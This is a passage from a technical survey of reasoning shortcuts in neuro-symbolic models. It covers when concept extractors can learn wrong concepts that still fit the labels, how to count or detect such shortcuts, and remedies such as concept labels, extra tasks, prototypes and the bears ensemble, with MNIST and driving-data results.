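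Using the same network for every part also matters. Suppose one network reads only the first picture, which is always a 1, and another reads only the second, which is always a 7. If the first network outputs 7 and the second outputs 1, the sum is still 8. Wang and colleagues extend their guarantee to several networks, but they have to assume that no network is always wrong. All these limits concern the average error. A follow-up, *Imbalances in Neurosymbolic Learning* (Tsamoura, Wang and Roth, 2025), studies how errors can differ greatly from one concept to another.

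The test can also reject a solvable task. For example, the rule "is the first digit smaller than the second?" fails the test because two equal digits always give "no". But if all 100 pairs occur in training, a network that answers every question correctly must assign the ten digits values in increasing order, and with only ten values available, it must read each digit correctly to do so. Wang and colleagues' condition is strict because they want a guarantee for every possible distribution of pictures, including one in which the only digit is a 3. A designer who knows which combinations occur can use a more exact test.

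### Finding the meaning of each group

He and Li assume that the extractor already groups its inputs correctly, giving all pictures of the same digit the same reading and different digits different readings. The remaining task is to match each group to a concept. Each group becomes a variable whose possible values are the concepts, and each training example becomes an equation, such as $a(4) + a(5) = 9$. The result is a constraint satisfaction problem, a standard type of puzzle for which efficient solvers exist. He and Li prove that a task is learnable exactly when this problem has one solution.

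If there is one solution, the number of examples $N$ needed for a concept error below $\varepsilon$ is

$$N > \frac{1}{\kappa} \log \frac{|\mathcal{B}|}{\varepsilon},$$

where $\mathcal{B}$ is the set of possible concept combinations and $\kappa$ is the probability of the rarest. After $N$ examples, the chance of not having seen a particular combination is at most $e^{-\kappa N}$, so the chance that any is missing is at most $|\mathcal{B}| e^{-\kappa N}$, and the formula makes this smaller than $\varepsilon$. For addition with 100 equally likely pairs and a target of 1%, it gives about 920 examples. This is a small number because the assumption has already done most of the work. The formula leaves out the cost of learning to tell a 4 from a 9, which He and Li expect to come from methods such as pretraining on unlabeled pictures.

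He and Li's test needs only a list of the concept combinations that occur. They point out that an earlier criterion, from *Deciphering Raw Data in Neuro-Symbolic Learning with Provable Guarantees*, requires the full distribution of those combinations.

When the puzzle has several solutions, He and Li count the concepts on which the solutions disagree. If they disagree on $d$ of $L$ equally common concepts, the average concept error with unlimited data is at most $d/L$. A puzzle with more solutions can have a smaller $d$. For example, if the label is the remainder after dividing the sum of two digits by 8, the model can swap 0 with 8, 1 with 9, or both. Including the intended solution, that makes four solutions, but they disagree on only four of the ten digits. If the label is instead the last digit of the sum, there are just two solutions, and they disagree on all ten digits. The second solution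 moves the digits 0 to 4 up by 5 and the digits 5 to 9 down by 5, so the sum either stays the same or changes by 10, which leaves its last digit unchanged.

Training on two tasks together can teach a network concepts that neither task determines alone. Every digit shares its remainder after division by 3 with at least one other digit, and the same is true of division by 4. But no two digits share both remainders, so a network that satisfies both tasks must read every digit correctly. When He and Li trained a network on both tasks together, it read between 94% and 99% of each digit's pictures correctly. With divisors 2 and 3, eight digits still share both remainders with another digit (0 and 6, for example), and accuracy ranged from 22% to 71%.

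The same experiments show that real networks can violate the assumption behind the theorem. Trained only on whether sums were odd or even, the network read nearly all odd digits as 0 and nearly all even digits other than 2 as 9, merging groups that the theory assumes it keeps apart. So even when there is a unique solution among one-to-one readings, a network can still learn a shortcut that merges concepts.

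For the driving dataset BDD-OIA, He and Li found 74,240 solutions that disagree on 15 of the 21 concepts. An unrestricted extractor has far more. But the test cannot show which solution a method will find. Abductive Learning reached 75.2% accuracy on actions and 66.9% on concepts, while a later variant reached 60.9% on actions and 88.4% on concepts.

### Symmetries of the constraints

Takemura, Inoue and Nishino, in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, use the same kind of puzzle to study where the extra solutions come from. In their addition example, the digits 0 to 3 must satisfy $a(0) + a(3) = 3$ and $a(1) + a(2) = 3$. There are four choices for $a(0)$, which fix $a(3)$, and then two for $a(1)$, which fix $a(2)$, so there are eight one-to-one readings, seven of them wrong. The shortcuts are symmetries, which are changes to the concepts that still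 satisfy all the constraints. In this example, exchanging 1 and 2 is one symmetry and exchanging 0 and 3 is another.

This suggests a quick check, which is to swap each pair of values in the intended reading and see whether the constraints still hold. Ten digits require only 45 swaps. If any swap works, the task has a shortcut, so passing the check is necessary. It is not sufficient, because some symmetries move three or more values at once. Takemura and colleagues give a counterexample with three concepts:

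$$a(1) \equiv a(0) + 1 \pmod 3, \qquad a(2) \equiv a(1) + 1 \pmod 3.$$

The intended reading is (0, 1, 2). Swapping any two values breaks a constraint, but (1, 2, 0) and (2, 0, 1) also satisfy both constraints. The constraints fix the cyclic order of the concepts but not the starting point. A label for any one of the three concepts would rule out the two unintended readings.

Shortcuts can survive even when the constraints link all the concepts together, as they do in this example. Conversely, the constraints in the benchmark task MNIST-Half fall into two unconnected sets, yet they allow only a single one-to-one reading. Takemura and colleagues leave finding a structural condition that guarantees a unique solution as an open problem.

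They also prove that deciding whether a task is free of shortcuts is coNP-complete, so no shortcut-finding method is likely to be fast on every task. A proposed shortcut is easy to verify, but proving that none exists is as hard as proving that a logical formula has no solution. Nobody knows a method that always does this in polynomial time (in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size). The proof turns any formula into a task whose shortcuts correspond one to one with the formula's solutions. Counting shortcuts is therefore as hard as counting those solutions, which makes it #P-complete and probably harder than deciding whether any exist. Given a list of possible fixes, each of which sets certain concepts to their correct values, finding the smallest set that removes all shortcuts is NP-hard.

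### Checking a task in practice

Tasks of moderate size can still be checked despite the worst-case hardness. The benchmark suite rsbench includes a tool called countrss that estimates the number of shortcuts before any training. It builds a logical formula in which each solution is a remapping that gives the correct labels. An approximate model counter then estimates the number of solutions without listing them all. Such counters typically add random constraints that each remove about half the solutions, count the few that remain, and scale up the result.

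To use countrss, a designer needs the rules and the concept vectors that can occur, but no images or trained model. The number of vectors limits the method because, according to Takemura and colleagues, it goes through every possible true concept vector. That is easy for the 3,125 vectors of MNIST-Half but infeasible for the Kandinsky task, where 18 concepts with three values each make about 387 million.

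Takemura and colleagues instead use answer set programming, in which the user describes what counts as a solution and a solver searches for one. Their program assigns one concept to each output of the network, forbids assignments that violate a constraint, and excludes the intended assignment. If the solver finds nothing, the task has no shortcuts of the kind searched for. The user must supply the constraints and the intended meaning of every output. The one-to-one version also requires equal numbers of outputs and concepts.

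For MNIST-EvenOdd, the solver found 35 shortcuts, which are the 36 valid readings derived in the previous section minus the correct one. Two labels, one for an even digit and one for an odd digit, are enough to remove them. For MNIST-Half, it found no one-to-one shortcuts but two that merge concepts. The training sums are 0 + 0, 0 + 1, 2 + 3 and 2 + 4, and a model that reads 2 as 3, 3 as 2 and 4 as 3 gets them all right. A designer who runs only the one-to-one version would therefore wrongly conclude that the task has no shortcuts. Trained networks do merge concepts, so it is safer to run the version that allows merging.

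A certificate based on only part of the training data can still be valid, because further constraints can remove solutions but never add any. For the same reason, the full dataset might exclude some shortcuts found using only part of it. For BDD-OIA, Takemura and colleagues used eight hand-written samples and reached their limit of 10,000 shortcuts in about half a second. When they repaired this small version by fixing one concept at a time, their method had to fix all 21.

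## Preventing wrong concepts, or knowing which ones to distrust

Reasoning shortcuts arise from the rules, the training data, the training objective and the extractor, so a remedy has to change at least one of these. Even a remedy that leaves the intended concepts as the only optimal solution can fail, because gradient descent may not find that solution. If no practical remedy works, a designer can train the model to report low confidence in the concepts that the labels do not determine.

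### Labels for the concepts

The most direct remedy is concept supervision, in which people label the concepts in some of the training examples and the loss gains a term that penalises wrong concepts. In the driving task, suppose they label every image that shows only a pedestrian or only a red light. These labels rule out a model that swaps the two. But a network that looks at the whole image can still report only a red light when both are present, because the car should stop either way. Ruling out every shortcut for such a network can require labeling every combination of concepts, and the number of combinations doubles with each new yes-or-no concept. Marconato and colleagues suggest in their overview that large pretrained models could supply the labels, but warn that these models misidentify even some basic concepts.

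A model needs far fewer labels if it uses the same network to read each object separately, because whatever the network learns about a 4 in one pair of digits also applies to a 4 in any other pair. This is why labels for two digits are enough to exclude all 35 shortcuts in MNIST-EvenOdd.

### Extra rules and extra tasks

A designer can also add rules. A model that mistakes pedestrians for red lights will predict a red light when someone crosses in front of a green one, which violates a rule that red and green lights never appear together. The rule doesn't help with images that have no green light, and a model could also satisfy it by failing to detect the green light. Adding rules requires no annotation, but it takes expertise and isn't possible for some tasks. For example, any constraint added to addition would change what addition means.

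Training on a second task that uses the same concepts combines the two sets of rules, because the concepts must now produce the correct label for both tasks. How much this helps depends on the second task. The tiny addition task from earlier, with 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5, allows 60 readings of its four digits. If the model must also predict whether the first digit is larger than the second, $a(4)$ must be smaller than $a(5)$, which leaves five options for that pair, and $a(3)$ must be larger than $a(2)$, which leaves three. Of the 15 remaining readings, 14 are wrong. In one of these, the model reads 2 as 1, 3 as 4, 4 as 3 and 5 as 6.

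The product is a better second label, because the sum $s$ and product $p$ of two numbers determine both numbers except for their order. They are the two solutions of

$$x^2 - sx + p = 0.$$

With both labels, the model can still swap 4 with 5, 2 with 3, or both, so four readings remain. For example, reading 4 as 5 and 5 as 4 still gives 9 and 20, so the correct reading is not the only one left, contrary to the overview. The comparison would settle the order, so the three tasks together leave only the correct reading.

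In 2023, Marconato and colleagues trained models to predict the sums and products of three pairs of digits. When trained only on sums, the Semantic Loss model had an F1 score of 99.5 on the sums and 0.0 on the digits. When trained only on products, it scored 100 on the products and 76.1 on the digits, and it never classified one of the digits correctly. When trained on both, it scored 100 on the labels and 99.8 on the digits, and DeepProbLog did equally well. Training on both requires labels for each task, and a suitable second task may not exist.

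More examples of the same task can also supply the missing constraints. Takemura and Inoue (2026), in *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*, tested this on MNIST-Half, which has the training sums 0 + 0, 0 + 1, 2 + 3 and 2 + 4. Their method stores the rules as rows of a matrix, with a 1 for each condition in a rule. If a rule has $n$ conditions with truth values $w_1, \dots, w_n$ between 0 and 1, they hold together to the degree

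$$\max\Big(0,\ \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i - (n-1)\Big).$$

Each entry in the matrix corresponds to one statement, such as "the first picture is a 2 and the second is a 3". Takemura and Inoue argue that training therefore corrects the specific outputs that break a rule, whereas softer methods can let a model satisfy the rules without choosing any digit.

With the four original sums, the method read 41.1% of digits correctly. In the standard MNIST test set, 0s and 1s make up about 41% of the pictures of digits from 0 to 4, so we would expect this score from a network that reads those two correctly and takes a shortcut on 2, 3 and 4. Adding the sum 0 + 2 = 2 excludes every shortcut, because it fixes the reading of 2, which in turn fixes 3 and 4. Yet accuracy rose only to 68.3%, and reaching 99.5% took seven sums. NeurASP, an older system that calculates its gradients with a logic solver, reached 97.4%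 with five sums when its rules listed the digit pairs one by one. With a compact but equivalent version of the rules, it stayed at 41.1%, so the way the rules were written affected what the network learned.

The comparison with other methods is less informative. DeepProbLog read only 0.2% of digits correctly, however many sums it was given. A model that misreads nearly every 0 cannot get 0 + 0 = 0 right, so this looks like failed training rather than a reasoning shortcut. In *BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of their Reasoning Shortcuts* (Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues, 2024), DeepProbLog got at least 90% of sums and about 43% of digits right on the same dataset. Accuracy on the sums would show what went wrong, but Takemura and Inoue do not report it.

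An extra rule can also create a new shortcut. Takemura and Inoue trained digit classifiers without any labeled 6s, but gave them the rule that a picture is a 6 if it looks like a 9 when turned upside down. A model can satisfy this rule by never calling an upside-down picture a 9. The Semantic Loss model did this and recognised none of the 6s. The matrix method recognised 92.3% of them, and DeepStochLog, which is based on probabilistic grammars, recognised 97.7%. On a second set of handwritten digits, these figures fell to 42.4% and 56.6%.

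### Penalties that need no concept labels

A reconstruction penalty requires a second network, the decoder, to redraw each picture from its concepts. People write the same digit in different ways, so the extractor also outputs some variables for style, and the theory assumes that these contain no information about the digit's identity. If the model merges two digits, the decoder lacks the information to draw the right one. On MNIST-EvenOdd, 34 of the 35 shortcuts merge at least two digits. The remaining shortcut reads 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 as 5, 7, 9, 1 and 3, and reads 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 as 6, 8, 0, 2 and 4. Every training sum is still correct (4 + 8 becomes 9 + 3, for example), and the decoder can learn to draw a 4 whenever the concept is "9". Besides the extra network, the main drawback is that reconstruction is impractical for complex images. Redrawing a pedestrian, for example, requires identifying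 which part of a street scene is the pedestrian, which usually takes further annotation.

Contrastive learning has a similar effect without a decoder. It trains the extractor to assign the same concepts to slightly altered copies of a picture and different concepts to other pictures. This discourages a model from reading both 3 and 5 as 4, but not from consistently swapping two digits. Contrastive learning is easier than training a decoder, but it has no formal guarantee, and the alterations must preserve the picture's meaning, since a 6 rotated too far becomes a 9.

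An entropy penalty rewards a model for spreading its predictions evenly over the concepts across a batch of examples. It penalizes a driving model that never predicts a pedestrian, but a model that swaps pedestrians and red lights scores the same as the intended model, because the swap only exchanges how often each concept is predicted. The penalty takes little compute, but an even spread is the wrong target when some concepts are rare.

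Smoothing prevents the extractor from assigning all its probability to a single concept vector. This rules out every deterministic shortcut, but it also rules out the intended solution, which is deterministic too. Mixed shortcuts that split their probability between vectors with the same label can remain. Smoothing adds little overhead, but it conflicts with training on concept labels and with reconstruction, which both favor confident concept predictions.

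### Reading each object separately

A network that takes both pictures in a sum as input can label a 3 and a 1 as a 1 and a 3 without changing the sum. Processing each picture separately makes this swap impossible. In the 2023 experiments with all 100 pairs of digits, none of the well-trained models that processed the pictures separately had a shortcut. Separate processing does not rule out the flipped bits in XOR or any of the 35 shortcuts in MNIST-EvenOdd, because these mislabel each object in the same way wherever it appears.

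Processing each object separately needs no labels if the objects come in separate pictures, and it reduces the number of examples required. In a street scene, however, another system must first find the objects, and its errors carry over into training. One object can also have several concepts, such as a shape and a colour, which cropping cannot separate.

### What training finds when the shortcuts are gone

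Marconato and colleagues combined several of these remedies on MNIST-EvenOdd in 2023. All the models read each picture separately. For concept supervision, the training data included labels for the 4s and 9s. Each cell gives the F1 score on the sums, then the F1 score on the digits, both averaged over ten runs.

| Remedy | DeepProbLog | Semantic Loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.1 / 0.1 | 99.3 / 0.2 | 98.1 / 0.3 |
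| Reconstruction | 79.8 / 0.1 | 99.5 / 0.1 | 76.3 / 0.0 |
| Entropy | 98.1 / 0.1 | 99.4 / 0.1 | 81.9 / 53.9 |
| Labels for 4 and 9 | 84.9 / 0.1 | 99.3 / 21.5 | 98.1 / 0.2 |
| Entropy and labels | 91.9 / 88.0 | 99.4 / 41.5 | 98.2 / 98.6 |
| All three | 95.4 / 96.2 | 99.5 / 47.2 | 98.1 / 98.5 |

Labels for 4 and 9 exclude every shortcut, but on their own they barely raised the digit scores of DeepProbLog and Logic Tensor Networks. The digit score is an average over ten digits, so recognizing a single digit perfectly would have added ten points. Scores of 0.1 and 0.2 therefore mean that these models misclassified even the labeled digits. The Semantic Loss model's 21.5 is about what we would expect if it learned only the two labeled digits. Adding the entropy penalty made a large difference to DeepProbLog and Logic Tensor Networks, probably because it moved them away from the shortcut they had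 learned, though the experiment doesn't establish this.

Such comparisons require tasks with known rules, known shortcuts and concept labels for testing, and these used to be scarce. *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2024) collected several in rsbench. The suite includes MNIST-EvenOdd, MNIST-Half, random logic formulas whose inputs are pictures of 0s and 1s, patterns of coloured shapes, artificial traffic scenes and the real driving images of BDD-OIA. For most tasks, a generator can produce test sets with new combinations of concepts, which reveal errors that can't be detected from the training labels.

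The suite also measures concept collapse, the share of concepts that a model never predicts. A model that predicts only seven of the ten digits has a collapse of 0.3. The shortcut that swaps even and odd digits uses all ten, so its collapse is zero even though every digit is wrong.

### Prototypes

Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, found a way to get more out of a handful of concept labels. Their network $f$ turns each picture $x$ into a vector, called an embedding. The prototype $\mu_c$ of a concept $c$ is the average embedding of its labeled examples. The closer a new picture is to a prototype, the more probable that concept becomes:

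$$p(c \mid x) = \frac{\exp(-\lVert f(x) - \mu_c \rVert^2)}{\sum_{c'} \exp(-\lVert f(x) - \mu_{c'} \rVert^2)}.$$

The network trains on the ordinary labels. If there are enough labeled examples, it also learns to place them near the right prototypes. Andolfi and Giunchiglia proved that labeling one picture per concept then rules out as many shortcuts as labeling every picture, as long as all pictures of a concept lie closest to the same prototype. The guarantee doesn't apply if, for example, some 4s lie closer to the prototype for 9 than to the one for 4.

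On MNIST-EvenOdd, labeling one picture of each digit raised DeepProbLog's accuracy from 87% to 98% on the sums and from 8% to 97% on the digits. Logic Tensor Networks' accuracy rose from 61% to 91% on the sums and from 13% to 95% on the digits. The Semantic Loss model's accuracy rose from 8% to 98% on the digits but fell from 99% to 97% on the sums. Its F1 score on the sums, which gives each possible sum equal weight, fell from 99 to 74.

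Some of this improvement may come from using the labels throughout training. Andolfi and Giunchiglia also gave ordinary networks the same ten pictures, along with many distorted copies. Pretraining on them brought digit accuracy to between 51% and 64%. Training on them again before every pass through the training data brought it to 95% for the Semantic Loss and 84% for DeepProbLog, but only 27% for Logic Tensor Networks. Prototypes were the only approach that worked well for all three methods.

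A second task was to decide whether three images of coloured shapes followed the same pattern. Without concept labels, DeepProbLog got 50% of the answers and 39% of the concepts right. Its answers were no better than chance, so its wrong concepts were not reasoning shortcuts in the strict sense. With prototypes, it got 99% of the answers and 94% of the concepts right. An ordinary network pretrained on the same labels got 81% of the answers and 92% of the concepts right when it had separate branches for shape and colour, but only 51% and 58% with a single branch for both.

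Prototypes work much less well when some concepts have no labels. In the shapes task, DeepProbLog's concept F1 score dropped from 94 to 65 with one concept unlabeled and to 42 with two.

### Real driving images

In their 2023 study, Marconato and colleagues improved DeepProbLog's concepts on BDD-OIA mainly by labeling them. An entropy penalty raised the model's F1 score from 71.4 to 72.1 on actions and from 39.4 to 48.1 on concepts. Concept labels alone raised the concept score to 60.5 but lowered the action score to 68.2. Using both gave 68.3 on actions and 61.7 on concepts. Even with labels, the model merged the concepts for turning left, because annotators had marked many of these concepts absent when they were present.

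Andolfi and Giunchiglia annotated 126 of the driving images for their prototypes. The concept F1 score rose from 8 to 16, but the spread across runs was about 15 points, so the gain is uncertain. Accuracy on the actions fell from 77% to 63%. Collapse dropped from 0.82 to 0.35, so the model used many more of the concepts, though it still did not recognise them reliably. The two studies' scores are not comparable, since DeepProbLog without a remedy scored 39.4 on concepts in one and 8 in the other.

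The data are part of the difficulty. Andolfi and Giunchiglia counted only 100 examples of the rarest concept in 16,080 training frames. They also show two frames of people crossing the road, only one of which is labelled "pedestrian". In the other, the car had stopped for a red light, so the annotators did not count the people as a reason for stopping. A network that recognised every pedestrian would therefore be wrong according to these labels.

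### Low confidence where the meaning is uncertain

If a driving model confuses pedestrians with red lights and is too expensive to fix, it would still help if the model were confident about green lights and unsure about the other two. Marconato and colleagues call such a model aware of its reasoning shortcuts, and their 2024 paper shows that standard models are not. On MNIST-Half, DeepProbLog's calibration error, the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy, was 69 percentage points for digits but only 2 for sums. A user who checked only its confidence in the sums would not have learned that its digit predictions were unreliable.

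Their method, bears, trains several extractors that all predict the labels well but disagree about the concepts. One might call both pedestrians and red lights "red light", while another calls them both "pedestrian". The average of the two is evenly split on these concepts but certain about green lights, which both extractors recognise. To train the extractor number $t$, bears maximises

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta_t) + \gamma_1\, \mathrm{KL}\Big(p_t(c \mid x)\ \Big\|\ \frac{1}{t}\sum_{j=1}^{t} p_j(c \mid x)\Big) + \gamma_2\, H\big(p_t(c \mid x)\big).$$

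The first term rewards correct labels. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new extractor's concepts are from the average of all the extractors so far, including the new one. The third is the entropy of the new extractor's predictions. The constants $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ weight the second and third terms.

On MNIST-Half, bears cut DeepProbLog's calibration error for digits from 69 to 37 points, while an ordinary ensemble reduced it only to 64. The error for sums rose from 2 to 9. On digit pairs absent from training, the error for digits fell from 87 to 38. On the driving images, where DeepProbLog had F1 scores of 72 on actions and 34 on concepts, the error for all concepts together fell from 84 to 58. It fell from 75 to 14 for the concepts behind moving forward and stopping, and from 79 to 10 for those behind turning right. The method makes the model's confidence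 in its concepts match their accuracy more closely, but it does not correct the concepts. Training time grows proportionally with the number of extractors, though five to ten were enough in these experiments.

### Why independent concepts cannot represent this uncertainty

Most neuro-symbolic predictors treat the concepts as independent once the input is known, because this makes the calculations much faster. This assumption also prevents them from representing many of the mixtures that awareness requires. For example, in the XOR task with one network for both bits, the only shortcut flips each bit. For the input 10, an aware model should give a probability of 0.5 to the correct reading, 10, and 0.5 to the flipped one, 01.

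Each bit is then equally likely to be 0 or 1. But if the model treats the bits as independent, it has to multiply these probabilities, and all four readings get 0.25. The readings 00 and 11 are impossible here because they would make the label 0. In general, if $p$ and $q$ are the probabilities that the first and second bits are 1, the model gives the correct label a probability of

$$p(1-q) + (1-p)q.$$

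This is 0.5 when both bits are uncertain, and 1 only when $p = 1$ and $q = 0$, or the reverse. Training on the labels therefore pushes the model towards complete certainty, whether it reads the bits correctly or flips them. According to the overview by Marconato and colleagues, van Krieken and colleagues proved that the independence assumption prevents awareness for most inference layers.

An ensemble avoids the problem even if each extractor treats the bits as independent. If one extractor assigns probability 1 to 10 and another assigns probability 1 to 01, their average assigns 0.5 to each and 0 to both 00 and 11.

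Van Krieken and colleagues' neuro-symbolic diffusion model, NeSyDM, achieves this with a single extractor. It starts with every concept hidden and reveals them over several steps, each of which takes into account the concepts already revealed. In the XOR task, it could reveal the first bit as 0 or 1 with equal probability and then choose the opposite value for the second. Within each step it treats the concepts as independent, which lets it reuse existing fast methods. Revealing both bits in the same step would therefore allow the impossible readings again. Training rewards the model for recovering hidden concepts, predicting the labels and spreading its probability over the concepts. According to the overview, NeSyDM matches or improves on bears in calibration and in concept accuracy on data from a different distribution. It also doesn't require choosing a number of extractors, but training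 it still takes a lot of computation.

### Labeling the concepts that need it most

Better confidence estimates can also reduce the number of concept labels people need to provide. In active learning, the model's uncertainty determines which examples people label next. Marconato and colleagues tested this in 2024 on patterns of coloured shapes, starting with a DeepProbLog model that had been given ten labeled red squares. When they selected objects using uncertainty estimates from bears, concept accuracy passed 90% after 50 labels. With DeepProbLog's own uncertainty, accuracy levelled off at around 75%, no better than with random selection. An overconfident model assigns as much confidence to its wrong concepts as to its right ones, so its uncertainty is of little use for finding the wrong ones. Accuracy on the task's final labels was high throughout, so it could not have guided the selection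 either.

### Renaming concepts after training

Renaming a model's concepts after training can correct some shortcuts without changing the training itself. Someone could show the model a few labeled pictures of each digit, note what it predicts, and rename its concepts to match the labels. This works for the shortcut that exchanges even and odd digits. Whenever the model predicts a 9, the picture shows a 4, so "9" becomes "4", and the other nine digits can be renamed the same way.

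Renaming fails once the model has merged two digits. Another MNIST-EvenOdd shortcut maps both 4 and 6 to 5. Renaming "5" as "4" leaves every 6 wrong, and renaming it as "6" leaves every 4 wrong. Because the prediction is the same for both digits, no rule applied to it can tell them apart. Renaming requires the concept remapping $\alpha$ to have an inverse, which exists only if $\alpha$ sends different concepts to different concepts.

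Renaming also fails if a network that sees both pictures swaps their digits in some pairs but not others, because the correct name would then depend on the pair. In their overview, Marconato and colleagues therefore suggest training with an entropy, contrastive or reconstruction penalty to discourage the model from merging concepts, then renaming the concepts afterwards. If the model merges them anyway, fixing this requires retraining the extractor.

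## When both the concepts and the rules are learned

The counts and guarantees so far assume that someone has written down the rules. Otherwise, a model must learn them from the same labels it uses to learn the concepts, as a concept bottleneck model does. Its concept extractor works like that of a neuro-symbolic predictor, but its inference layer starts with no rules and usually learns a weight for each pair of concept and label. To score a label, the layer multiplies each concept's value by its weight for that label and adds up the results. A user can read from the weights how much each concept contributed to a prediction, and can correct a wrong concept and see the prediction change. Both uses depend on the concepts meaning what their names suggest.

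Many of these models train on concept labels as well as final labels. Without them, the concepts are anonymous, meaning that an output stands for the digit 3, for example, only after someone compares it with labeled pictures once training is over.

### A rule that fits three kinds of pairs out of four

Bortolotti and colleagues illustrate the problem with a model that must classify the sum of two digits as odd (1) or even (0). The training data include every combination of odd and even digits except an even digit followed by an odd one. Suppose the extractor outputs 0 for every even digit and 1 for every odd digit, and the inference layer learns to subtract the second output from the first.

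| Pair | Example | Concepts | Learned rule: $c_1 - c_2$ | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| even, even | 4, 2 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| odd, odd | 7, 3 | 1, 1 | 0 | 0 |
| odd, even | 7, 2 | 1, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| even, odd (not in training) | 2, 7 | 0, 1 | −1 | 1 |

The model is right on every training pair but wrong on every missing one, where its answer is not a valid label. With the correct rule, it would have answered correctly despite misreading the digits, because 0 + 1 is odd. A model that reads the digits perfectly can still learn the wrong rule, such as "the first digit is odd and the second is even", which also fits all the training pairs.

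Bortolotti and colleagues call a solution a joint reasoning shortcut if it reaches the maximum likelihood but its concepts, its rules or both differ from the intended ones by more than a change of names.

### Harmless renamings

Suppose a model reports every 3 as "7" and every 7 as "3", and its learned rules treat "7" as three and "3" as seven. Only the names are wrong, and someone with a few labeled pictures can correct them. Bortolotti and colleagues therefore accept any pair of a concept remapping $\alpha$ and learned rules $\beta$ of the form

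$$\alpha(g) = \psi(P_\pi\, g), \qquad \beta(c) = \beta^*\big(P_\pi^{-1}\, \psi^{-1}(c)\big).$$

Here $\beta^*$ is the correct rule, $P_\pi$ changes the order of the concepts, and $\psi$ renames the values of each concept without merging any. The learned rules must undo both changes before applying the correct rule, so the model gives the right label for every input, including inputs whose concept combinations were absent from training.

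This makes the definition of a joint reasoning shortcut more lenient in one respect than the definition for fixed rules. When the rules are supplied, flipping both bits in the XOR task is a reasoning shortcut, because the names of the bit values come with the rules. When the model learns the rules, the flip only renames the values, which is harmless. Marconato and colleagues write in their overview that every reasoning shortcut can also be seen as a joint reasoning shortcut, but the flip is an exception.

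### Why there are so many

A small version of the parity task shows where the extra solutions come from. It uses only the digits 0 to 3, includes every pair in training, and applies one network to both pictures. A model with the correct rule must either preserve the parity of all four digits or change it for all four. In either case, each digit has two possible readings, so there are 16 + 16 = 32 solutions, 31 of them wrong.

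If the model learns the rule, we can think of the inference layer as a table with 16 entries, one for each pair of readings. The extractor now only has to give even and odd digits different readings. There are 12 ways to read 0 and 2 as one digit and 1 and 3 as another. Each uses only four entries of the table and the other 12 can hold anything, so each fits $2^{12} = 4{,}096$ different tables, for a total of 49,152 solutions. Another 48 ways to read the digits merge only the even digits or only the odd ones. Each leaves seven entries free, which adds 6,144 solutions. The remaining 24 ways merge nothing and leave no entry free. They only rename the digits, which is harmless, so they don't count as shortcuts. The total is 55,296 joint shortcuts, compared with 31 ordinary ones.

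Bortolotti and colleagues report about 111,000 and 63. Both figures match this calculation if the model may also swap the two pictures, which doubles the number of solutions. Their text gives the range as 0 to 4, which is five digits, but the figures fit four. With eight digits, they estimate about 262,000 ordinary shortcuts and $5 \times 10^{20}$ joint ones.

Most of these solutions are near-duplicates. If we count tables that differ only in unused entries as one, the 55,296 joint shortcuts reduce to 60. If we also count renamings as one, only three remain: merging 0 with 2, merging 1 with 3, or both. The unused entries have no effect as long as the extractor never produces the readings that would use them. But if someone repairs the extractor, its corrected readings will use entries that training never set.

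### What the theorem requires

The earlier identifiability theorem for fixed rules also covers learned rules. If a task has no deterministic joint shortcuts, every model that reaches the maximum likelihood has the intended concepts and rules, up to renaming. The theorem still requires the earlier assumptions, but a learned linear layer does not automatically satisfy extremality. Bortolotti and colleagues prove that a layer does satisfy it when its weights make one label nearly certain for each concept vector.

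Addition meets the main condition if all 100 pairs of digits occur in training and one network reads both pictures. A model that merged 3 and 4 would give the same answer for 3 + 0 and 4 + 0, so it would get at least one of them wrong. The same argument works for any two digits, so the network must give each digit its own label, although the labels may be swapped. Given those labels, the 100 pairs determine the whole addition table. Parity fails the condition even with all 100 pairs, because replacing a 0 with a 2 never changes the answer.

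### What trained models learned

Bortolotti and colleagues tested several models that learn their own rules, and DeepProbLog, which had the correct rules. Deep Symbolic Learning stores its rules in a table like the one above. The self-explaining network must also reconstruct the pictures. Before scoring, the researchers renamed each model's concepts to match the true digits as closely as possible. To score the rules, they fed the true digits, renamed in the same way, into the inference layer. Each cell gives the F1 scores on labels, digits and rules, averaged over five runs. The training data included all pairs.

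| Model | Addition | Parity |
|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog (rules given) | 98 / 99 / – | 99 / 43 / – |
| Concept bottleneck | 98 / 99 / 100 | 90 / 9 / 54 |
| Deep Symbolic Learning | 96 / 98 / 100 | 94 / 7 / 52 |
| The same with probabilistic logic | 91 / 92 / 90 | 99 / 7 / 50 |
| The same with a bears ensemble | 76 / 87 / 67 | 99 / 30 / 36 |
| Self-explaining network | 97 / 80 / 75 | 99 / 49 / 53 |

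Most models recovered both the digits and the rule on addition, as the theorem predicts, but none did on parity. Both single-extractor versions of Deep Symbolic Learning had a collapse of 0.80, so they used only two of the ten digits. They scored about 7 on digits, which is what a model that distinguishes only even from odd would score. Their rule scores were close to chance because most true digits lead to table entries that training never set.

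The theorem does not cover a model that falls slightly short of the maximum. The concept bottleneck model had a small entropy penalty. Without it, the model still scored 98 on sums but only 74 on digits and 37 on the rule.

When classifying images of coloured shapes, the concept bottleneck model scored 99 on labels, 19 on concepts and 1 on rules. On the driving images of BDD-OIA, it scored 62 on labels, 43 on concepts and 42 on rules. The driving result is weaker evidence of shortcuts, because a model that gets so many labels wrong is far from the maximum likelihood.

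### Concept labels do not fix the rules

Bortolotti and colleagues then trained the concept bottleneck model on the parity task with the even-odd pairs missing. They tried adding concept labels, rule labels, or both. Rule labels pair the true digits with the correct answer and train the inference layer directly.

| Extra labels | Label F1, training kinds of pairs | Label F1, missing pairs | Rule F1, missing pairs |
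|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99 | 1 | 47 |
| Rules | 99 | 1 | 58 |
| Concepts | 97 | 40 | 31 |
| Both | 97 | 97 | 69 |

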